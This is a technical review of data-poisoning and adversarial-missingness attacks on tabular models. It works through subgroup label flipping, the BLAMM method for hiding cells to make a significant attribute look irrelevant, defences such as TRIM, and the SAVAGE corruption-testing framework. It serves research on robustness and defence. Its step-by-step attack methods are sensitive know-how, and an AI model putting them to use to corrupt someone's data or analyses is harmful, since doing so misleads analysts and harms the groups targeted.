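| FeatureMatch | worst 5 | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| FeatureMatch | worst 10 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| ClusterMatch | worst 1 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
| ClusterMatch | worst 5 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| ClusterMatch | worst 10 | 12.1 | 24.0 | 22.4 |

Damage is measured in percentage points. At α = 2, accuracy on one FeatureMatch group, Black women who had finished high school, fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

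These are the worst groups, ranked by measured damage, rather than typical ones. With groups this small, a few test rows can shift the damage by several points, so the top figures are probably partly due to luck. Luck may also partly explain why doubling the poison sometimes reduced the damage, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the irregular loss surface of neural networks. The number of poisoned rows is also uncertain. They report 48 for the attack that reached 66.7 points, but 48 is the size of the group, and at α = 2 their own rule would add about 97.

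Collateral damage averaged 1.4 points over the five worst groups at α = 1. Damage that small makes an attack hard to notice, but it can still add up to more errors than the attack causes in the target group, because the rest of the population is much larger. In a population of 10,000 with a target group of 50, a target damage of 34 points means 17 additional errors, while 1.4 points for everyone else means about 139. Some of those 139 are probably noise from retraining, since one text model had slightly negative collateral damage.

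### Which groups are easy to attack

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models suffered more damage. The attack flipped existing labels instead of adding rows, and targeted 63 groups in the Adult dataset, each with at least 100 training rows. The largest neural network suffered 82% more target damage than the smallest model when half of a group's labels were flipped, and 89% more when two thirds were. On artificial data with two features, a logistic regression's boundary hardly moved, because correctly labelled rows from neighbouring groups held it in place. A network with two layers of 300 units could bend its boundary around the poisoned group.

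In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found that a group's size was not strongly correlated with the number of added rows needed to attack it. They took the low earners in every group defined by up to three categorical attributes in the Adult dataset, which gave 4,338 groups. The clean model, a linear SVM, already misclassified at least half of the cases in 1,602 of these groups. For each of the other 2,736, they looked for the smallest number of added rows that would make the model misclassify half of the group. Gupta and colleagues did find more damage in larger groups on text and images, but they poisoned a fixed share of each group, so larger groups also received more bad labels.

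A difference in loss did predict vulnerability. It compares two models' losses on the clean table: the clean model's, and that of the model that misclassifies the group but otherwise fits the table as well as possible. If the two losses are close, the model can get this group wrong while adding little loss elsewhere, and the attacker needs few rows. If they are far apart, the clean rows around the group make the attack harder. The finding makes sense, although Rose and colleagues tested only linear SVMs.

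### When no defence can work

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no defence is possible for some learners. They assume two labels, a population of k non-overlapping groups, and a learner that is given each row's group. The learner assigns one label to each group, using only the training labels in that group to choose the label with the fewest errors. They call such a learner locally dependent. The majority-vote model for the loan table is an example.

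The attacker copies every row in the smallest group and adds the copies to the table with the opposite label. Each row then appears once with each label. If the genuine labels were all reversed, the same attack would produce the same table, so no rule based only on the table can identify which half of the group's rows is genuine.

The smallest of k groups has at most n/k of the n training rows, so the attacker never needs more than n/k rows and often needs far fewer. With 1,000 rows and five groups, the attacker needs at most 200, but if the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 rows are enough with a probability above 99%. Gupta and colleagues extended the argument from the smallest group to any group, for attackers who flip existing labels.

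How far this carries over to real models depends on how much their predictions rely only on nearby training rows. Nearest-neighbour models fit this assumption well, as do some linear models with more parameters than rows. The Adult network fits it less well, and no group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments, even at α = 2. Alparslan's single-row attacks, which are subgroup attacks on a group of one, show a similar pattern. They almost always reversed a random forest's prediction and hardly ever reversed a logistic regression's. They succeeded as often on CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, as on the tabular foundation models.

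The theorem covers only defences that work from the table alone. Someone with a small, carefully checked set of rows from the group could see that the model's labels there are wrong, but they would have to know which groups to check.

### Defences in practice

Jagielski and colleagues tested existing defences on face images and film reviews, not on Adult. One of the defences, TRIM, trains a model, drops the rows with the highest loss, retrains, and repeats until the set of remaining rows stops changing. They gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned rows, which a real defender would not know.

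This can go wrong in the loan table. Suppose the attacker adds 500 rows with X = 1 and Y = 0, so that the X = 1 group has 400 positives and 600 negatives. The model gives these applicants a 0.4 chance of repaying. A genuine positive among them has a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92, while a poisoned row has a loss of only −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The 100 positives with X = 0 have the highest loss, 1.61. TRIM has to drop 500 rows, and the 500 with the highest loss are the genuine positives. It keeps every poisoned row and no positives, so the retrained model never predicts repayment.

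TRIM sometimes worked very well on the face data. At α = 2 it cut the target damage in the worst-hit group from 48 points to −2, but in another group the damage rose from 24 to 26. Activation clustering, which looks for odd clusters in a network's hidden layer, found all the poisoned faces in one test. But it also threw out a quarter of the training set, and the target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

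Small amounts of poison cause the opposite problem, because they resemble a small genuine group. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a subgroup attack on bird photographs, with 2% of the training set poisoned. The victim model was trained with a method meant to help minority groups, which finds the rows that a first model gets wrong and repeats them when training a second. The method selected 98% of the poisoned rows and 95% of the rarest genuine group. Accuracy in the target group fell by 31.4%, compared with 0.8% when the researchers prevented the poisoned rows from being repeated. A defence that removes outliers stopped the attack but also removed most of the rarest group. Both results come from images, but neither mechanism depends on pixels.

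Another possible defense is to hide the group from the model. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tested this on CT scans. When researchers flipped the lung cancer labels of one sex only, the gap in error rates between men and women came close to its maximum of 1. When they first removed demographic information from the numerical features that the model used, the gap never exceeded 0.046. But a small gap does not mean the model is good, because a model that cannot tell men from women may spread the damage over both.

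### Poison in the group that it harms

All of the label-flipping attacks on groups described here put the bad rows in the group the attacker wants to harm. For a locally dependent learner this is the only option, since rows elsewhere have no effect on the group. In most models, rows outside the group also affect it. In the one-parameter regression from the previous section, the prediction at x = 1 is w. A bad row inside that group lowered it from 1 to 0.8, while one outside the group, at x = 3, lowered it to 0.33.

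Rose and colleagues allowed poisoned rows outside the targeted subgroup. Like Gradient Canceling, their main attack starts from a set of bad parameters and adds rows that push the model towards them. On linear models it can outperform random label flips inside the subgroup, but it also chooses the rows' features, so the two attacks differ in more than where they place the poison.

The attack in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) aims to make a model treat men and women differently. It adds rows in small batches. Before each batch, it trains a stand-in model on the table so far and uses it to choose which of the two groups receives the next rows. Rows added to the advantaged group get a positive label and rows added to the other group get a negative one, so some of the poison that hurts one group is placed in the other. The attack needs no gradient from the victim model, and it works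 on decision trees. On COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, it widened the gap in error rates between men and women by 0.775 for a decision tree, whereas the older attacks slightly narrowed it. But these figures come from adding as many bad rows as there were genuine ones. The tree's accuracy fell by 0.31, and the drop across all the tables and models ranged from 0.04 to 0.42, which a victim would usually notice.

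Zhu and colleagues, too, found with SAVAGE that the most harmful rows may lie outside the group that suffers.

The choice of group is just as rigid. Jagielski and colleagues picked three columns by hand, attacked the resulting groups at three fixed rates and ranked them by damage. Rose and colleagues covered many more groups, but they still worked from a list, defined each group only by categorical attributes and attacked each one separately. Neither method adjusts a group's definition to see whether attacking a slightly different group would do more harm, and the difference can be large. Among women in clerical jobs in the Adult table, Rose and colleagues needed poison equal to 7% of the training set, about 1,100 rows, to make the model misclassify those listed as "not in family". For those listed as "unmarried", a group of similar size that the clean model also classified perfectly, they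 needed only 2%, or about 310 rows.

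## Attacks that only hide values

Almost every attack described so far put something false into the training table. An attacker who supplies the data can also mislead the victim by choosing which cells to blank out before handing the table over. This is called adversarial missingness. The attacker changes and adds nothing, so every visible value is true.

In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2026) designed value-hiding attacks on ordinary prediction models. The same team introduced the idea in 2023, but those early attacks worked only on models of cause and effect whose variables jointly follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which excludes any data with a yes-or-no label. They also worked only if the victim handled missing values with one particular statistical method.

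The usual defences miss this kind of attack. Range checks and outlier detectors look for odd values, and this attack adds none. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes that digital signatures don't help either. Even if a laboratory signs each measurement to make changes detectable, someone who passes the data on can still drop some of the measurements.

In the basic version, the attacker needs the complete training table and must know how the victim will handle the missing values and what type of model the victim will train. This is a stronger position than that of the subgroup attackers in the previous section, who never saw the training table.

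### Probabilities instead of a list of cells

A mask marks which cells of the table to hide. A table with N rows and d columns has 2^(N×d) possible masks, too many to try them all, and a gradient cannot guide the search because each cell is either hidden or visible.

Koyuncu and colleagues have the attacker choose a missingness mechanism instead, which gives the probability of hiding each value in a row, given everything in that row. The attacker tunes these probabilities and draws an actual mask from them only at the end. A probability can move from 0.50 to 0.51, so gradients become useful again. Statisticians usually have to guess the mechanism, but here the attacker designs it. Since the probability of hiding a value can depend on that value, the gaps are in general missing not at random under Rubin's classification of such mechanisms.

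If φ stands for the numbers that define the mechanism, the attacker's problem has two levels:

outer: choose φ to minimize g(w\*) + λ·Ω(φ)

inner: w\* = argmin over w of f(w, φ)

In the inner level, the victim deals with the gaps and then trains a model with parameters w. In the outer level, g measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For example, g can be the squared distance between w\* and target parameters, or the distance between the model's predictions and the predictions the attacker chose. Ω is the expected share of hidden cells, and λ sets the penalty for each hidden cell.

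Unlike an error budget, the penalty λ·Ω does not cap the number of hidden values. The search can hide more values as long as doing so brings the model enough closer to the target. In one experiment below, it ended up hiding 40% of a column.

The mechanism affects the victim's training only through a random draw of the mask, so the victim's actual loss has no gradient with respect to φ. Koyuncu and colleagues replace that loss with a differentiable one, the loss that the victim would minimize on average if the table were very large. This replacement depends on how the victim handles missing values.

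### If the victim drops incomplete rows

In complete-case analysis, the victim deletes every row that has a gap and minimizes the average loss J over the set S of complete rows:

(1/|S|) Σ J(x_i, w), summed over the rows i in S

S is random, because it depends on the mask. As the number of rows grows, this average approaches the expected loss of a row given that the row is complete. Let v(x) be the probability that the mechanism leaves a row with contents x complete. By Bayes' theorem,

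E[ J(x, w) | complete ] = E[ v(x)·J(x, w) ] / E[ v(x) ]

The stand-in applies this to the actual training rows, writing v_i for the probability that row i stays complete:

f(w, φ) = Σ v_i·J(x_i, w) / Σ v_i

Dropping rows therefore amounts to reweighting them. A row that the mechanism hides 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1. The probabilities v_i change smoothly with φ, so f does too.

In the 1,000-row loan table, suppose the mechanism blanks a cell with probability p in each of the 400 rows where X = 1 and Y = 1. Blanking any cell removes the whole row, so the total weight of those rows falls to 400(1 − p). The learned relation disappears at p = 0.9375, or 375 rows, the same threshold as for deleting rows outright. Because the choice of cell makes no difference, someone who audits the gaps column by column could find them all in a column that nobody cares about.

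### If the victim fills gaps with the mean

Mean imputation is harder to handle because the filled-in value depends on every visible cell in the column, so hiding a cell in one row affects the values filled in for other rows. Koyuncu and colleagues deal with this in two steps, which are easiest to follow when the attacker masks a single column.

They first treat the filled-in value μ as fixed. Each row then contributes its true version if the cell is visible and a version with μ if it is not, so on average

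f(w, φ) = (1/N) Σ [ v_i·J(x_i, w) + (1 − v_i)·J(x_i with μ, w) ]

In effect, every row splits into two partial copies whose weights add up to one. The second step restores the dependence of μ on the gaps. With a_i for the true value of the column in row i, the mean of the visible values approaches

μ(φ) = Σ v_i·a_i / Σ v_i

which also changes smoothly with φ.

These formulas reproduce the loan table's threshold of 375 hidden cells for mean imputation. At p = 0.9375, the visible X values are 125 ones and 500 zeros, so μ = 0.2. The 500 positives consist of 25 rows with a visible 1, 100 with a 0, and 375 with the filled-in 0.2. Their mean is (25 + 375 × 0.2)/500 = 0.2. The mean for the negatives is also 100/500 = 0.2. Because X now has the same mean in both classes, a logistic regression gives it a coefficient of exactly zero.

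Koyuncu and colleagues derived a third stand-in for victims who predict missing values from the other columns with a linear regression. It replaces μ with the regression's prediction, and the attacker fits the regression with the weights v_i. None of the stand-ins covers median imputation, and the same derivation would fail for a binary column because its median changes in jumps.

### BLAMM and its cost

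The solver is called BLAMM, for Bi-level Formulation for Learning AM Mechanisms, where AM stands for adversarial missingness. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the victim's model to its minimum on the stand-in, which is an ordinary regression with weighted rows.
2. Evaluate the outer objective, that is, the distance from the target plus the penalty for hidden cells.
3. Compute the gradient of that objective with respect to φ, using the same implicit-function formula as the attacks on individual rows, with φ in place of the poisoned row's features.
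4. Move φ a small step against the gradient.

The mechanism is either a small neural network or a separate set of probabilities for each row. The network has 100 hidden units, takes the whole row as input, including the label, and returns the probability of each combination of hidden cells. It could also produce gaps for new rows, whereas the separate probabilities apply only to the table at hand.

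Step 1 takes time proportional to the number of rows. In the 2024 experiments, the longest search took less than half an hour on a desktop processor. The main constraint is the number of masked columns. If the mechanism may hide m columns, each row has 2^m combinations of hidden and visible cells, and the stand-in needs a weighted copy of the row for each one. With 1,000 rows, that makes 4,000 copies for two columns and more than a billion for 20.

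Koyuncu and colleagues found that masking one or two carefully selected columns was enough for their attack, BLAMM. The person running BLAMM has to choose those columns, which suits an attacker who already knows which column matters but not a stress-tester who wants to learn which columns are dangerous.

### Making an attribute look irrelevant

In the main experiments, the attacker tries to convince an analyst that an important attribute has no effect. Analysts often judge whether an attribute has an effect by a p-value, the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true coefficient were zero. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence that the attribute matters.

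Koyuncu and colleagues used four public tables and picked one highly significant attribute in each. Their target parameters were those of the model that fits the data best when that attribute's coefficient is zero, which is the model the victim would get if the column did not exist. BLAMM then learned which values of the attribute to hide. The researchers drew 20 masks from the learned mechanism and, for comparison, 20 masks that hid the same share of the column completely at random.

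The table gives results for cases where the attack matched the victim's way of handling missing values. On the clean data, all four p-values were below 0.001. The p-values and test scores come from the 2024 version.

| Table and attacked attribute | Victim's method | Share of the attribute hidden | p-value, attack | p-value, random gaps | Test score, clean | Test score, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
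| Wine quality, alcohol | mean | 5.5% | 0.81 | below 0.001 | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Wine quality, alcohol | drop rows | 14.9% | 0.64 | below 0.001 | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit, instalment rate | mean | 4.5% | 0.87 | below 0.001 | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| German credit, instalment rate | drop rows | 9.2% | 0.79 | below 0.001 | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| Diabetes, sex | drop rows | 12.5% | 0.83 | 0.004 | 0.54 (error) | 0.56 (error) |
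| California housing, median income | mean | 18.1% | 0.79 | below 0.001 | 0.42 (error) | 0.59 (error) |
| California housing, median income | drop rows | 40.2% | 0.10 | below 0.001 | 0.42 (error) | 0.58 (error) |

In every row of the table, the attack succeeded and random gaps failed. The attack also worked against regression-based imputation, hiding between 9% and 15% of the column in the wine and credit data but 41.1% in the housing data. So the headline figure of less than 20% missing values holds for housing prices only when the victim fills gaps with the mean.

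A high p-value is weak evidence by itself, because it can also mean that too little data remains to measure the effect. The changes in the coefficients are stronger evidence. When the victim dropped incomplete rows, the coefficient of alcohol in the wine model fell from 0.90 to 0.04 under the attack but only to 0.89 with random gaps. With mean imputation, the coefficient of income in the housing model fell from 0.45 to zero under the attack and to 0.35 with random gaps.

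Other coefficients changed to make up for the loss. In the housing model, the coefficient for the average number of rooms went from −0.12 to 0.35, and the coefficient for the average number of bedrooms went from 0.78 to −1.42. An analyst would get the wrong sign for both, although the attacker did not touch either column.

These attacks steer a model to a wrong conclusion that the attacker has chosen, often with little loss of accuracy. The attacker's target is the model that leaves out a chosen attribute, so accuracy drops only as far as the other columns fail to replace that attribute. In the wine table, the other columns can predict quality almost as well without alcohol. In the housing table, nothing replaces income, and the error rose by about 40%. On the other three tables, an owner who monitors only test performance would have little reason to suspect an attack.

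### When the attacker guesses the wrong method

An attacker may not know how the victim handles missing values, so Koyuncu and colleagues also tested each attack on victims who used a method it wasn't built for. One of these methods was MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), a popular program that predicts each incomplete column from the others in several rounds. The next table lists the cases in which the attacked attribute became insignificant, for the three datasets on which they ran both attacks.

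| Victim's method | Attack built for mean imputation | Attack built for dropped rows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | housing, wine, credit | housing, wine, credit |
| Dropping rows | credit | housing, wine, credit |
| Regression imputation | credit | wine, credit |
| MICE | credit | credit |

The attack built for dropped rows transferred better, probably in part because it hid two to three times as many cells.

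MICE was the most robust method, but the p-value makes it look safer than it was. In the housing model, income stayed highly significant under the attack built for dropped rows, even though the fitted coefficients ended up much closer to the attacker's target than with random gaps (a relative distance of 0.27 versus 1.16). In a large table, even a badly distorted coefficient can be significant. However, the victim in these tests ran MICE only once per table, while statisticians normally run it several times and pool the results, which the team acknowledged in 2024 can weaken the attacks.

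### Twins and the effect of birth weight

The second experiment tested attacks on an estimate of an average treatment effect, the average change in an outcome if everyone received a treatment instead of no one. It used the Twins data, which cover 11,400 pairs of twins with birth weights under 2 kg and which researchers use to test methods for measuring such effects. The treatment is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death in infancy. Among the lighter twins, 17.69% died, compared with 16.08% of the heavier twins, so the true effect is −1.61 percentage points.

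Koyuncu and colleagues kept one randomly chosen twin from each pair to imitate ordinary data, in which nobody sees both outcomes. The victim trains a model on the treatment and 30 other attributes to predict death, uses it to predict each baby's risk with and without the treatment, and averages the differences.

The attacker wanted the estimate to be +10 points, which would mean that heavier babies die far more often. They could hide values only in two columns, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain. One way to push the estimate up is to hide the length of the pregnancy for heavier twins who were born very early and died. After mean imputation, these deaths appear to follow pregnancies of average length, so the model attributes them to being the heavier twin.

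BLAMM used a logistic regression as its stand-in for the victim, but the team tested the resulting gaps on two neural networks, TARNet and T-Net, and on a causal forest, a variant of the random forest. The team also limited the attacker to a share of the rows, as if several suppliers had contributed to the dataset. The attacker knows this share, and BLAMM accounts for it by treating the remaining rows as always complete. The table gives the estimated effect in percentage points after mean imputation, averaged over five trials.

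| Estimator | Attacker controls 100% of rows | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| TARNet | 10.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| T-Net | 10.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 | −1.5 |
| Causal forest | 7.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of the two columns hidden | 7.2% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

An attacker with access to all the rows hid 7.2% of the values in two columns and moved the estimate from −1.61 to about 10 for three of the four estimators. When the attacker had only a quarter of the rows, the estimate usually still had the wrong sign but was far from the target, and T-Net's estimate stayed close to the truth. Hiding the same share of values at random gave estimates between −4.7 and 0.0. According to Koyuncu and colleagues, the estimates were also too high when the victim filled in the missing values with MICE instead of the mean.

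They also compared the attack with gaps in which the chance of hiding a value depended only on the values in the masked columns. These values are missing not at random, but the estimates stayed near the truth. The same was true of the loan table when the adversary hid X wherever X was 1, regardless of the label.

An attacker who supplies only some of the rows has to hide a conspicuous share of their values. With a quarter of the rows, hiding 12.5% of the two columns overall means hiding half of the attacker's values in those columns. With half of the rows, the attacker also hides about half. The overall rate of missing values looks unremarkable, but an owner who computes it separately for each supplier would notice the gaps at once.

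In the Twins setting, if the draw of one twin per pair did not depend on the other attributes, the owner could also run a check that uses neither of the attacked columns, by comparing the death rates of heavier and lighter twins. This check fails in most observational data, where analysts need the model because treated and untreated people differ in other ways.

### Defences

Nobody has yet built a defence specifically for adversarial missingness. The team tested data valuation, which people use against ordinary poisoning. It scores each training row by how much the row helps on a small clean validation set, and the victim discards the lowest-scoring rows before training. Existing scoring methods cannot handle missing values, so the victim first filled them with the mean. The team used the attack built for dropped rows.

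*Exploiting the Data Gap* reports poor results from scoring rows and discarding the low-scoring ones. On the housing table, KNN-Shapley made income significant again, but only after the victim had discarded 30% of the rows. On the wine table, LAVA failed even after the victim had discarded half of the rows, with the p-value still close to 0.1. The coefficients also remained six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true values. The low scores may not fall on the rows that matter. Under an attack on complete-case analysis, most of the damage comes from the rows with hidden values, and discarding other rows does not restore those values.

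Koyuncu and colleagues expect methods that model the data and the missingness mechanism together to be more resistant, but they did not test any. These methods must assume something about the mechanism, for instance that gaps in different columns are independent once the full row is known, and an attacker can design a mechanism that violates the assumption.

The transfer results suggest a simpler check, which is to handle the missing values in several ways and compare the resulting models. Under the attack built for mean imputation, income had a p-value of 0.79 in the housing model when the victim filled gaps with the mean, and almost zero when they dropped the incomplete rows. A difference that large should make an analyst suspicious. The check is weaker against the attack built for dropped rows, which misled victims using either method, but MICE still gave different results on the housing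 and wine tables.

### If the aim is poor test performance

Koyuncu and colleagues used the distance to a target model or a target treatment effect as the outer objective, rather than trying to make the model predict as badly as possible. They chose the target models to keep the loss of accuracy small. Their 2024 conclusion that hiding data can "significantly compromise model accuracy" fits only the housing results.

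Their framework would allow it, though. The attacker would set g(w\*) = −L_val(w\*), where L_val is the held-out loss used in the attacks on individual rows. BLAMM would need no other change. The stand-ins describe the victim regardless of the attacker's goal, and the gradient would change only in the factor that measures how the outer objective responds to the parameters.

The mechanism that comes out would be different, however. In the loan table, let the mechanism again hide X with probability p where X = 1 and Y = 1, and let the victim fill the gaps with the mean and train a logistic regression. The stand-in gives these values:

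| p | Coefficient of X | Loss on clean test rows | AUC on clean test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 0.9375 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

An attacker who wants X to look irrelevant stops at p = 0.9375, while one who wants the worst predictions continues to p = 1, where the relation is reversed. The attacker would again use the loss as the objective, because the loss rises steadily with p and the AUC does not.

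The loss is only a substitute for AUC, though, and a high loss does not always mean a low AUC. A model whose probabilities are far too extreme can have a very high loss and still rank every case correctly. A search that maximizes the loss could therefore hide values that make the probabilities much worse but leave the ranking, and so the AUC, largely unchanged.

A version of BLAMM aimed at test performance would still be awkward as a stress test. Its output is a neural network or a long list of probabilities, one set per row, and nobody can tell from these whether a broken form or a careless clerk could have produced the gaps. It would also need a new stand-in for every way of handling missing values, and a victim model that trains to a smooth minimum. Zhu and colleagues inject missing values to harm test performance, but they run the victim's actual pipeline, so they need neither the stand-ins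 nor the smooth minimum. Their gaps also follow patterns that a person can read.

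## How SAVAGE describes a corruption

SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors) stress-tests whole pipelines. Zhu and colleagues cite regulation as one reason for such a test. For example, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to stay accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle. SAVAGE searches only the corruptions its notation can express, so the notation limits what the test can find.

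### The dependency graph

A dependency graph shows what each error depends on. It has up to four kinds of nodes:

- the clean attributes, such as the true label Y
- a corrupted copy of each attribute, marked with a star, so that Y\* is the label as it appears in the training table
- noise variables, which are random numbers drawn afresh for every row
- an optional selection indicator S, which is 1 if the row enters the training table and 0 if it does not

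An arrow into a corrupted copy means that the value at its start affects how likely or how severe the error is. If the wage field is empty more often for patients whose insurance status is "self-pay", an arrow runs from insurance status to the corrupted wage. This does not mean that insurance affects wages; wages probably affect insurance. SAVAGE does not need to model that relationship, because the clean table already exists and the graph only has to describe the errors. The graph is therefore much easier to draw than a causal diagram of the whole domain.

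Random label flips depend only on the true label Y and a random number N, so their graph is N → Y\* ← Y. If the records show 0 for everyone in one demographic group D, regardless of their true label, the graph is D → Y\* ← Y, with no noise. If a computer error in a gynaecology ward loses some of the female patients, the graph is N → S ← G, where G is gender.

No arrow may leave a corrupted copy or S, so one error cannot directly cause another. Errors can still occur together because several corrupted copies may share a noise variable. For instance, a lost page of a form would leave several fields blank in the same row.

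### Patterns, functions and templates

The graph leaves open which values trigger an error. The pattern φ settles that with one range for each clean attribute that has an arrow into the corrupted copy:

φ(t) is true if l_A ≤ t[A] ≤ u_A for every such attribute A

Here t is a row and t[A] is its value in column A. Equal bounds give a condition such as "label = yes", and leaving out one bound gives "age at most 30". Since all the conditions must hold at once, a single pattern cannot select exactly the people who are under 25 or over 60.

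A corruption function F then determines what the selected rows contain:

t\*[A\*] = F(the values with arrows into A\*) if φ(t) is true, and t[A] otherwise

F is deterministic, and the randomness comes from the noise variable, usually a number N drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For example, if F blanks the cell whenever N ≤ p, the cell is blanked with probability p.

A template is a corruption function whose numbers are not yet set. "Hide the income with probability p where age is between l and u" is a template, and setting p = 0.8, l = 18 and u = 30 turns it into a function. A search can tune these numbers, which are the corruption parameters.

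A complete data corruption process consists of the graph, a filled-in template for each corrupted attribute (and for S, if rows can disappear), and the distributions of the noise variables. SAVAGE applies it to each row in three steps:

1. Draw the noise variables.
2. Work out S and drop the row if S = 0.
3. For each corrupted attribute, check the pattern and, if it holds, apply the function.

### Hidden loan outcomes

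In the loan example of Zhu and colleagues, Y is an applicant's true outcome, D is a demographic attribute, and the error hides some of the outcomes. The template is

F(Y, D, N) = missing if N ≤ p, and Y otherwise

φ: D = d and Y = y

The corruption's parameters are p, d and y. Setting p = 0.95, d = minority and y = reject hides the outcomes of 95% of the minority applicants the lender rejected, and of no one else.

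The example is slightly inconsistent because Y is supposed to record repayment, but "reject" is the lender's decision, and a rejected applicant never had a loan to repay. To avoid this problem, the invented rows below treat Y as one outcome column with the values repaid, defaulted and reject.

| Applicant | D | Y | N | Pattern holds? | Y\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minority | reject | 0.31 | yes | missing |
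| 2 | minority | reject | 0.97 | yes | reject |
| 3 | minority | repaid | 0.12 | no | repaid |
| 4 | majority | reject | 0.40 | no | reject |
| 5 | minority | reject | 0.88 | yes | missing |
| 6 | majority | defaulted | 0.05 | no | defaulted |

Applicant 2 keeps the true outcome because the draw of 0.97 is above 0.95. The low draws for applicants 3 and 6 have no effect because the pattern doesn't select those applicants.

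Here the missing value is the label. A pipeline usually can't train on unlabeled rows and drops them, so these gaps act like selection bias. Dropping applicants 1 and 5 lowers the rejection rate among minority applicants in the data from three in four to one in two.

### Crimes that the police record

The policing example combines two errors in one process. Y now says whether a person committed a crime, and Y\* is what the police recorded. The label template flips the record for people in one demographic group with one true label:

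F(Y, D, N_Y) = 1 − Y if N_Y ≤ p_Y, and Y otherwise

φ: D = d_Y and Y = y_Y

With y_Y = 0, it records some innocent people in that group as offenders. A selection template removes rows, because the police collect no data where they don't patrol:

F(N_S) = 0 if N_S ≤ p_S, and 1 otherwise

φ: Z = z_S and X = x_S

Z is the zip code and X is a socio-cultural trait. Each of the two errors has a probability and two attribute values, so the complete process has six parameters.

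For labels with more than two classes, Zhu and colleagues split the interval from 0 to p_Y into pieces and assign each piece a wrong class. If p_Y = 0.3, draws up to 0.2 could turn class A into B, and draws from 0.2 to 0.3 could turn it into C.

### Constraints from the user

The user can limit what SAVAGE may consider, first of all through the error budget. SAVAGE can calculate the expected share of affected rows without running the pipeline. For a single pattern,

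expected share = p × (rows that the pattern selects) / (all rows)

With 1,000 rows and a budget of 10%, a pattern that selects 400 rows can have a p of at most 0.25, while one that selects 80 rows can have p = 1. A 10% budget can therefore erase a column's values for an entire subgroup.

The budget limits only the average number of corrupted rows, so a single draw can exceed it. With 400 selected rows and p = 0.25, the average is 100, but about one draw in twenty corrupts fewer than 83 or more than 117.

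When a corruption combines two errors, the expected share of corrupted rows must not double-count rows that both patterns select. Suppose the policing table has 1,000 rows. The label pattern selects 200 of them, whose labels are each flipped with probability p_Y = 0.2. The selection pattern selects 100, each removed with probability p_S = 0.5, and 20 rows match both patterns. Selection removes 50 rows on average. Of the 40 expected flips, two fall in removed rows, which leaves 38. The expected share is 88 of 1,000 rows, or 8.8%.

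Other constraints restrict the parameters or the graph. A user can keep the probabilities within plausible limits, for instance based on how often a field has been empty in the past. Validation checks and legal rules can also rule out errors. For example, if an online form cannot be submitted without a date of birth, that column should have no missing values.

The user can also choose how much to leave to the search. A user who doesn't know what might go wrong can set no constraints, and another might allow only missing values. Someone who suspects a particular mechanism can fix the whole graph, so that SAVAGE tunes only the numerical parameters.

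### Who decides what is realistic

Zhu and colleagues call their corruptions adversarial and realistic. They use "adversarial" to mean the most harmful corruption within the bounds of what the user considers realistic, and they stress that it need not be rare or extreme. SAVAGE relies on the user's constraints beforehand and the user's judgment afterwards to determine whether a corruption is plausible, and has no plausibility test of its own.

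It can be hard to judge whether a pattern found by SAVAGE is realistic. In a table of Indian patients, SAVAGE hid values for people with at most two pregnancies, no family history of diabetes, and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. A doctor could imagine why diagnosed patients without affected relatives might skip a question about their family, but the limit on pregnancies is harder to explain. Readable patterns make this discussion possible but don't settle it, and an owner who wants the pipeline to pass could dismiss every damaging pattern as far-fetched.

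*Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2024) uses missingness scenarios written by hand before the experiment, based on how people might behave. In one scenario for the same diabetes table, the probability of a missing family history is 0.2 for women and 0.1 for men. In another, it is 0.25 for people with a family history and 0.05 for those without. Every group has some missing values in these scenarios, whereas a SAVAGE pattern puts them all in one group, which few real faults are likely to do.

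### May an error depend on the true label?

In Arif Khan and colleagues' scenarios for the diabetes table, whether a value is missing depends on sex, age or the missing value itself, but never on the label. Zhu and colleagues consider this the key difference from their own patterns, which can use the label. They argue that gaps in real data often depend on the label, citing loan records that lack repayment histories for the groups most likely to default, and that a test without such cases is too optimistic.

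*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) describes, for example, a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury are less able to report their medication, so whether this value is missing depends on the outcome the model predicts.

*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) describes a 2010 scheme by Ding and Simonoff that classifies missing values by whether their absence depends on the label, on features that are always visible, or on features that can be missing. The paper also notes that there is little research on missingness mechanisms for prediction.

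Researchers sometimes exclude dependence on the label for convenience. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, assume that once all the features are known, the pattern of missing values gives no further information about the label. They acknowledge that this pattern can reveal the label in practice, but leave these cases out because they are particularly difficult, which is a reason to test for them.

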